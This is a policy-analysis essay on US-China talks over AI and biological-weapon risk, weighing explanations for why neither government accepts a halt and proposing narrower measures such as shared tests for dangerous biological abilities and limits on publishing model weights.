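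The talks are weak evidence that secret interest in weapons is the main obstacle to a halt, because talks without a halt would be nearly as likely if the main obstacle were something else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that secret interest is the main obstacle. If it is, talks without a halt are 95 percent likely. If something else is, they are 85 percent likely. After seeing talks without a halt, the observer should raise the estimate to only about 22 percent (0.19 ÷ 0.87).

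The public record most directly supports economic rivalry and distrust as explanations, because officials have said they want to win and have acted accordingly. For example, the American government restricted chips days before a friendly summit. Nothing in the announcements suggests that a government wants AI-designed biological weapons, but this is only weak evidence against such a motive, since a government that had it would be unlikely to say so publicly.

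A narrower proposal would reveal more, such as a ban only on training models, including military ones, on the most dangerous biological data. This would cost technology companies little, so a government worried mainly about economic growth could accept it. A government that refused, or demanded an exemption for its military laboratories, would show that it valued the dangerous capability itself. It might still want that capability for vaccines, so analysts would have to look at what the exempted laboratories did, such as whether they also worked on ways to spread an agent.

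Distrust should weaken if checking becomes easier. If a government that had refused a halt began funding ways to monitor data centres and offered to test them in its own, its real concern was probably that others would cheat. Refusing every form of inspection would be harder to interpret. The United States did so in 2001 partly to protect drug companies' secrets, which had nothing to do with weapons.

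How governments respond to new evidence would show whether they doubt the danger. An official who knows only the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models could reasonably remain unconvinced, but a larger trial with current models that found a strong effect should change that official's mind. If both governments accepted that result and still refused any limit, doubt could no longer explain their refusal. They might instead build up their defences, as the United States did after the anthrax letters, which would mean that the evidence had made them value AI more.

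There is some precedent for treating the talks as a first step. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in June 1963, signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, and agreed to limit some of their missiles in 1972. Qi recommends this kind of gradual progress, and a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" after the Beijing summit. The record since 2024 is less encouraging. The first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva that May, produced nothing substantial, according to Zheng. Later that year Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, an agreement Zheng calls largely symbolic. Bessent's military understanding extends that principle to other operations, but it has not brought the two countries noticeably closer to limiting AI development.

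The two governments' next opportunity is in December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. A definition of "incident" that included biological misuse would be a small advance. Common tests for dangerous biological abilities would be a larger one, because any trigger would depend on them. A joint rule against publishing the weights of models that failed those tests would be the first real restriction on terrorists' access. Both countries could keep training models under all three measures.
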